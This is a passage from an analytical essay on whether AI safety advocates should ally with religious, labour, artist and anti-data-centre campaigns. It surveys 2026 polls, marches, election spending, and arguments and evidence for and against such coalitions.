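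Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies supports the declaration because he wants AI to serve families, workers and the common good. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) quotes him accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists want technology to change or extend human nature. By Toscano's reasoning, an AI system that did exactly what its developer intended would still be wrong if it was meant to take a person's place.

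Richardson, who directs communications for the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes a similar concern about dignity. Participants in New Orleans discussed the idea that being a person depends on vulnerability, relationships and love as well as reasoning. A chatbot that imitates intimacy could damage people's sense of worth, and legal protection for its speech could blur the difference between people and machines. These concerns support the bans on AI personhood and false identity more than a limit on training, since a small model can also imitate a friend.

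Richardson adds that religious communities have networks of trust that could help with the problem, but that many feel unprepared to deal with AI.

Other conservatives give reasons closer to those of the AI safety movement. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told NBC News that big technology companies were racing to create AI smarter than humans and that his group wanted to keep humanity in control. Allen calls AI "a fundamentally anti-human technology" and describes himself as one of the "quasi-Luddites" among the signatories. He compares the problem to poison in the water supply, which people of any party would oppose.

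Catholic concern about human control also extends to nuclear weapons. At the gathering behind the Rome Declaration, Cardinal Baldassare Reina insisted that no machine should be at the centre of decisions about humanity's survival, according to Religion Watch's *On/File*. A declaration on AI and nuclear weapons published by The Elders, a group of former leaders, supports efforts in the spirit of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. It calls on governments and companies to enable a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", using verification and outside evaluations. It is more specific about how to restrain AI companies than the longer Pro-Human declaration.

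### Taking the principles to the public

The institute polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles in February. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 percent chose keeping people in charge, with strong oversight, and 10 percent chose fast development with light regulation. Among Trump voters, 73 percent chose the first option. That option also promised privacy, accountable companies and protection for children, so it was hard to reject.

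The support figures for individual principles are more useful. Sixty-nine percent supported the prohibition on superintelligence, the lowest figure reported for any principle, although only 9 percent disagreed with it. Off-switches had 83 percent support, and protecting children from emotional exploitation had 77 percent. These answers do not show how voters would feel about a ban that raised prices or delayed a medicine.

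Tegmark considers child safety the best political starting point. According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, he thinks lawmakers could first require tests before companies release products to children and later extend the tests to wider dangers. But the declaration's principle on chatbot testing covers suicidal thoughts, mental illness and "other known harms", and tests for loss of control would have to be very different.

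Other groups present the declaration in their own way. The international campaign group Ekō's sign-up page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), asks people to oppose billionaires who treat the world "as a laboratory". It complains about surveillance, propaganda and rising energy bills, an issue missing from the declaration's principles. It also says AI should not wipe people out. A politician who receives these signatures will not know which complaints persuaded people to sign.

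### Marches in London and San Francisco

Groups can protest together without a shared text. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched in London with Pull the Plug, a new group mainly concerned with AI's present harms. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and asked for slower development of frontier AI. Pull the Plug wanted the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public, usually chosen by lot, study a question with expert help and recommend a policy.

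Such an assembly could decide on a pause or on rules for chatbots and jobs, so Pull the Plug's demand would help alignment only if the assembly's members came to see loss of control as a serious danger. Some people in the AI safety movement already had doubts about the joint march. One objected that talking about present harms unconnected to alignment made it harder to explain the danger of superintelligence.

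PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions, according to its organising director in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* This condition keeps the group's demands clear, but a resident who wants cleaner air and has no opinion on pausing AI development would have little reason to join.

Protesters in San Francisco made a narrower demand on 21 March, asking the heads of the leading AI companies to commit to pausing frontier development if their competitors did the same. It addressed the race between companies and left out jobs, art and children. A company would risk little by agreeing, because the promise would bind it only once all the others had agreed too. Outsiders would still need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

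### Money in elections

The Future of Life Institute has supported its principles with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, it cannot endorse candidates, unlike super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, supports the industry and has raised more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched the Guardrails Alliance to oppose such groups, with backing from technology workers and unions. The news site Blavity reports that the alliance had raised about $5 million and planned to raise at least $15 million more, which would bring its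 total to about a fifth of Leading the Future's.

The Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 to support Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Two groups that campaign on AI safety also supported him, including Public First, which is led by two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat. Bores had sponsored a state law on the safety of frontier models, but one of his advertisements was about Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. Thomas founded the alliance to stop what she called an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology industry. Bores therefore had support from people worried about catastrophe, harm to children and concentrated power.

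AI safety funders and Sanders backed opposing candidates in a North Carolina Democratic primary. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First's political organisation, and an affiliated super PAC spent more than $1 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee. Sanders endorsed her challenger, Nida Allam, who criticised Foushee for benefiting from an AI company's money. Foushee won narrowly on 3 March, the day before the Progressive Democrats of America and the AI safety groups published their joint declaration.

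## The arguments for and against an alliance

An alliance between the AI safety movement and the outside campaigns could take three forms. They could merge into one movement with a shared programme, leaders and public identity. They could stay separate and cooperate only to support or oppose a particular bill, as they did when Congress tried to block state AI laws. Or each group could pursue its own demands without coordination, although donors on one side might fund the other.

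No merged movement exists, but the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, comes closest. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the businessman Frank McCourt. It works on policy, campaign messages and the design of AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". If "open" includes open weights, the members will have to agree on what to do about models too dangerous to release.

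### The claim that everyone is fighting the same companies

Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from the politics of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), made a broad case for an alliance on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI does harm because a few companies can make decisions that affect everyone, and nobody can stop them.
2. This is true whatever AI can do. If models are weak, companies impose faulty systems on people, and if models are powerful, companies gamble with everyone's lives.
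3. People worried about either danger therefore need the same things: slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny.
4. They should act together politically, even if they go on disagreeing about the science.

A commenter disputed the third step, arguing that if AI is weak, its harms are smaller and its benefits may outweigh them. The commenter compared this to wind farms, which harm wildlife but aren't bad overall. Futerman replied that he was addressing people who already thought the risks were too high, and that for them the reason no longer mattered much.

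He is largely right about who is responsible. OpenAI, for example, is being sued by newspapers, bereaved parents and nine states. The remedies the two sides want overlap much less, because a company could accept a licence for training data, a contract on workplace AI and an age limit on chatbots and still be free to train larger models. Another commenter predicted that the two sides would agree that tests are needed but disagree about which ones to run. Futerman replied that they should run both kinds, because every extra hurdle slows the companies down.

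He also noted that small coalitions had held back geoengineering for at least a decade. But geoengineering had no paying customers, while AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, and their investors have a great deal to lose.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends that people who fear concentrated power form a coalition against it, even if their reasons differ. It urges some AI safety advocates to go to union meetings, churches and town halls. They would at least learn which remedies people there want.

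### The coal plant analogy

When Ellen asked AI safety funders to pay for artists' lawsuits, one reader defended the idea with an analogy. An environmental group wants to stop a coal plant because of its carbon emissions. Local residents are angry because the plant will spoil their view, and the developer lacks proper planning permission. Moving the plant would satisfy the residents but not the environmental group. The reader thought the group would still be "insane not to support the locals", because their protests and lawsuits delay the developer and cost it money. New sites are hard to find, so the developer might give up, and some residents might come to care about emissions.

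The analogy depends on three premises:

1. Enough delay and expense can end a project rather than move it.
2. The residents' remedy does not make the larger problem worse.
3. The environmental group loses little by helping.

Ellen had pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another. But many electricity companies could use cheap natural gas instead of building a new coal plant. A frontier developer that loses a site, however, still wants the computers. The first premise is therefore strongest where developers have run short of other sites. Estimates of the delay range from hours for a ban in one small state to months for a national ban.

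The second premise is also uncertain, because local size limits could scatter computers across many small sites and make a later compute cap harder to enforce. The objections to an alliance mostly concern the third premise.

### The need for numbers

The AI safety movement is small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that the San Francisco march of March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. About 300 marched in London a month earlier, at what was then PauseAI's largest protest. By comparison, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped. If one in a thousand members of the AFL-CIO's unions came to a protest, about 15,000 people would attend, 50 times as many as in London.

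Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the AI safety movement would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied itself with groups that have power of their own. His argument assumes that large numbers of supporters influence politicians, that warnings about extinction will not attract enough people, and that allies would get their own supporters to back AI safety.

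There is good evidence that larger protests have more political influence. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, so the researchers could compare similar areas with different turnouts. Places with good weather had larger rallies, followed by stronger local movements, more Republican votes in 2010, and more conservative voting by their members of Congress.

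Evidence for the second assumption comes from a randomised trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. The 3,467 British adults in the trial read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* also describes plans for American experiments, but this trial covered only Britain. It also predates the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made the danger seem less remote.

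The third assumption is the weakest. Union members join for better pay and conditions, and the AFL-CIO has declined to support even a moratorium on data centres. Unions also disagree with each other. Arria describes the groundbreaking of a Michigan data centre that Representative Rashida Tlaib condemned as "disgusting". The president of North America's Building Trades Unions attended and said his members were proud to help build it. An AI safety group that sided with Tlaib would gain some allies in the labour movement and lose others.

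Small groups can also succeed without a mass movement. ControlAI, with three full-time staff, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures, although the government's AI bill has stalled.

### Support without conditions

Ellen proposed in 2025 that people worried about AI safety should fund groups already fighting AI companies, whatever those groups thought about extinction. He reasoned that such groups could mobilise supporters quickly if they had money for staff. Funding groups with very different politics would also make it harder for AI to become a dispute between left and right.

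He wanted the support to be unconditional because the groups were suspicious of money connected with the technology industry, and donors who seemed to be buying influence would confirm that suspicion. He described a fund that had cancelled a promised grant for unexplained political reasons. The recipient, who had an excellent network, then cut ties with the AI safety movement.

Unconditional grants would make a donor more trustworthy, but the donor would also give up any say over what the money achieved. An artists' group might spend it winning royalties, and a digital-rights group might campaign for open weights. The same money could have paid for alignment research or a campaign for a pause. Ellen accepts this trade-off more easily than most alignment advocates do because he thinks alignment research cannot succeed.

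His timing also depended on a prediction that investment in AI might soon crash, and he wanted groups ready to press the weakened companies. The companies' revenues have grown rapidly since then.

### Barnett's case against siding with opponents of AI art

Matthew Barnett, who then worked on forecasting AI progress, wrote *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* in December 2022, after artists had protested against AI-generated pictures. "Neo-luddites" was his name for the protesters. He did not object to agreeing with them that AI should slow down. He objected to supporting their policies on the grounds that anything was better than nothing. Besides the possible harm to alignment research from limits on training data, he gave three reasons:

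| Barnett's premise | Reply from commenters |
|---|---|
| AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms, so a limit on one leaves the others free and changes the kind of AI that developers build | Almost any rule that makes risky research harder or less profitable will slow it |
| The protesters do not share the fear of extinction, so their rules will help only by coincidence | Advocates can judge each rule separately, and labels on AI content might help a little |
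| Lawmakers may find a bad rule hard to replace | A law on image generators could set a useful precedent for other AI systems |

Barnett is right that slowing AI does not always make it safer. One commenter showed why by comparing the compute needed to build very powerful AI in different ways. In an illustration with invented figures, the best possible algorithms would need 10 units of compute to build such a system without any attempt at alignment and 30 to build an aligned one. Today's cruder methods would need 100, and the result would probably be misaligned.

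A limit of 50 units would prevent the crude approach but still allow an aligned system. A limit of 20 would be worse, because developers could build only the misaligned version. A limit of 5 would prevent all three and allow more time, but if governments then raised it slowly, it would pass through the range where developers could build only misaligned systems. Nobody knows the real figures, or even whether the order is right, and the commenter reached no firm conclusion. But artists and residents would choose a limit to protect their incomes or water, so it could fall anywhere on the scale.

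Barnett made one exception, for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. He thought there might then be little choice but to join "vaguely friendly groups" and help them pass badly designed rules. Four years later, Amodei warned of AI agents that might take over the internet within a year. Someone who believes Amodei could accept Barnett's reasoning and still want an alliance.

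### Agreement on words alone

Some people in the AI safety movement fear a "conflationary alliance", whose members unite around a word they understand differently. A parent may use "safe AI" to mean a chatbot that never discusses suicide methods, while an alignment researcher means a model that does not deceive its developers. Both can sign the same statement, but the larger or louder group will probably be the one that tells legislators what the alliance wants.

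Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives two reasons why safety would lose out to other causes in a popular movement. The best policies change as the technology does, but members may see a change in demands as a betrayal. Members also have no visible measure of success in reducing the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Leicht expects members to turn to inequality, the environment or dislike of technology companies, where they can see results.

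Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm such an alliance. Others point out that the measures they think necessary are drastic, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight advanced chips. Politicians would accept these measures only if they understood the danger fairly accurately, and publicity about other harms might not help them understand it.

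McCoy called this attitude "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will pass some kind of AI law and that the groups that organise will shape it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underestimate the public. She says the climate movement can contain many disagreements because its members share the goal of limiting warming, and that AI groups might find a common aim if they met regularly.

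Leicht's point about changing policies applies less to laws than to slogans. He uses a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as an example of a demand that would be unworkable today, but the EU's AI Act contains that number and lets officials revise it. A movement could ask for a competent regulator with power to update the rules, although this would be harder to express as a slogan.

Leicht prefers separate organisations with narrow aims. He praises Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Artists and workers could have similar groups, and none would need to claim that extinction was its main concern.

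### The risk of becoming a left-wing cause

When Sanders announced his data centre moratorium in March 2026, a critic on LessWrong made a case against it that has four parts:

1. The public associates the moratorium with the left and with the environment.
2. Some of the environmental claims, especially about water, are weak.
3. If AI safety groups support it, opponents will dismiss every later safety bill as more of the same.
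4. Those later bills, and any treaty, will need votes from both parties.

The critic's ideal outcome was for the bill to draw attention to the idea of a pause and then fail. Even some left-wing supporters of AI safety share the worry about polarisation. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by one such supporter, predicts serious trouble if AI becomes a contest between left and right, but considers such a contest almost inevitable. A reader of Transformer added that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing government.

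So far, opinion has not divided neatly along party lines. A statement from the Economic Policy Institute and its allies cites a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep existing rules on AI security. The poll does not show that Republicans would support a moratorium, but Texas's Republican governor has paused grid connections for data centres, and voters in conservative towns have limited the size of data centres.

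Avoiding environmentalists would not protect the AI safety movement from attacks by the right. In September 2026, The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused Amodei and his allies of trying to form an "AI cartel" that would shut out smaller competitors. It compared a global AI agreement to the Paris climate treaty, but its main complaints were about company leaders, unelected experts and negotiation with China. An alliance with small businesses or unions might help answer the charge that safety rules serve the largest companies.

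### Symbolic victories and false claims

Masley fears that voters will accept the wrong measure as enough. He imagines an election in which one candidate wants to regulate dangerous AI models and the other wants to ban data centres. He thinks most voters would see the second candidate as tougher on AI. Once a moratorium had passed, politicians could claim the credit, and rules for frontier models would then seem like an unnecessary second AI law.

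States have passed both kinds of law. New York adopted a law on frontier models in December 2025, seven months before its governor paused large data centres, and California passed its chatbot law and SB 53 in the same session. These cases do not settle the matter, because nobody knows what legislators would have done with fewer demands on their time. If voters are satisfied by whichever measure comes first, AI safety advocates have reason to get rules on models passed early.

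Masley also argues that alignment advocates depend heavily on trust because they ask people to believe something extreme about the future. If they try to make data centres unpopular by repeating claims about water that they think are false, listeners can reasonably suspect that their warnings about extinction are tactical too. Masley adds that such claims would attract people who do not check evidence to a field where almost everything requires difficult judgement.

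He says he knows of no AI safety group that does this. His argument therefore counts against a way of campaigning, and a group could avoid the problem by supporting a rule on who pays for power lines without mentioning water. Another advocate has warned that correcting people about data centres can sound like calling them stupid. This person thought advocates should still correct the error, but also acknowledge that the companies face few rules and care little about the places where they build.

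Critics already suspect AI safety groups of choosing their messages for effect. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find out what turns people against AI. Ng has a commercial interest in AI, but the practice he describes exists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where creators of videos about romance novels and technology tips learned to warn their audiences about rogue AI.

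This supports Leicht's fear that politicians will dismiss public concern as astroturf, a paid campaign disguised as a popular one. He thinks state AI laws survived in the Senate partly because the opposition to overriding them looked genuine. A campaign that discloses its funding is harder to discredit, but secret grants to parents or artists could damage groups that had real supporters before the grants.

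### Relations with people inside the companies

One critic of Ellen's proposal wanted to protest against AI companies without destroying relations with their staff. The critic argued that outside pressure makes a company act, and that sympathetic insiders help direct that action towards something useful. If those insiders saw the movement's lawsuits as a nuisance, the critic said, they would become convinced that it was acting in bad faith.

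Ellen replied that years of good relations had helped the companies grow. He argued that if advocates always avoided conflict for fear of losing access, company leaders held all the power. He preferred the methods of animal welfare groups, which publicise a company's failings and then offer it specific commitments to sign. The critic agreed that working only from inside had failed and wanted to combine the two approaches.

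Events since then suggest that lawsuits do not stop employees from speaking out. In July 2026, senior staff called for slower development while their companies already faced suits from authors, newspapers and families. But the AI safety movement had not organised most of those suits, so staff had little reason to blame it. Access matters most for the independent evaluators now working inside companies, because the companies decide what evaluators can see. A law that guaranteed access would make good relations with the companies less important.

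### Why the outside campaigns are wary

The outside campaigns have their own reasons to keep their distance from the AI safety movement, and the first is its funding. The AI Now Institute and its partners launched their People's AI Action Plan against a White House plan they said was "written by and for tech billionaires". The AFL-CIO promised AI that would benefit everyone, "not just tech billionaires and corporate shareholders", according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). These statements were aimed at the industry and its political allies, but much of the AI safety movement's money also comes from people who got rich in technology. The movement's largest funder has been the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

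Some of that money went to AI companies. Moskovitz's foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan has said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might think something was going wrong. Transformer also quotes a former Biden official on how Washington sees effective altruists (EAs): "on the left they think EAs are the devil".

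*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) defends the movement against the suspicion that its warnings are meant to help the companies. Alexander points out that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

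This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not show that the groups are independent. A campaigner who fears extinction might still hesitate to attack a donor's company. A better test of independence is whether groups with money from Anthropic supported rules that Anthropic opposed. The same test applies to the outside campaigns, since Weingarten's union has also accepted millions from AI companies.

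Talk of extinction may also put people off. There is little direct evidence of how union members respond to it. Their leaders usually speak about jobs, pay and surveillance, and although Weingarten has talked about extinction, that doesn't show how her members feel about it. One reader of a proposal for broader AI safety campaigns wrote that they would refuse to join a movement devoted only to extinction, because it would feed the companies' hype, but would join one that opposed the harms already visible. People who share that view might work with an AI safety group on chatbots but refuse to sign its statement on superintelligence.

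### What radical groups do to moderate ones

Both sides also worry about being blamed for the other's most extreme members. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people outside the movement celebrated it online.

Research on other movements suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical group. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable in comparison.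 Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The study had no control group, so other events could have contributed.

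Disruption can also harm the cause as a whole. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in which some British participants read an article about such protests. The share who named the environment among the country's top problems rose by 13 percent (apparently percentage points) from a baseline of 13 percent. Support for environmental policies rose by 3 percent from 47, but the share who considered themselves environmentalists fell by 5 percent from 54. Reading about the protests did not measurably change people's concern about climate change or what they intended to do.

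None of these studies covered AI groups or cases of attempted murder. They also presented the radicals and moderates as separate organisations, which Leicht says is essential. He doubts that AI safety groups with the same donors could persuade the public that they were separate. A merged movement would make that even harder.

### How the objections apply to each arrangement

| Objection | Merged movement | Cooperation on a single measure | Parallel action |
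|---|---|---|---|
| Badly aimed rules | Strong, because members must support each other's demands | Applies only if the chosen measure is bad | Applies to donors, but other groups can stay neutral |
| Agreement on words alone | Strong | Weak once there is a detailed text | Does not apply |
| Association with one party | Strong | Depends on the measure's sponsors | Weak |
| Satisfaction with a symbolic measure | Applies | Applies if the measure is symbolic | Applies, because the outside campaigns would continue anyway |
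| Use of false claims | Strong if members share publicity | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Damage to relations with company staff | Strong | Depends on the measure | Applies mainly to donors who fund lawsuits |
| Distrust of technology money | Strong | Weak if no money changes hands | Applies to grants |
| Blame for extreme members | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

The arguments for an alliance also support different degrees of cooperation. The coal plant analogy supports only parallel action, or at most a grant for the residents' lawyer. Small numbers are a reason to cooperate when a particular vote is close. Futerman's argument comes closest to supporting a merged movement, but even he wanted existing groups to continue their separate work.

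Acting in parallel also has a drawback: nobody negotiates over details that could serve both sides, such as adding chip counts to the Sanders bill's reports on data centres. An AI safety group could ask the bill's sponsors for that change without endorsing a claim about water or joining a permanent coalition.
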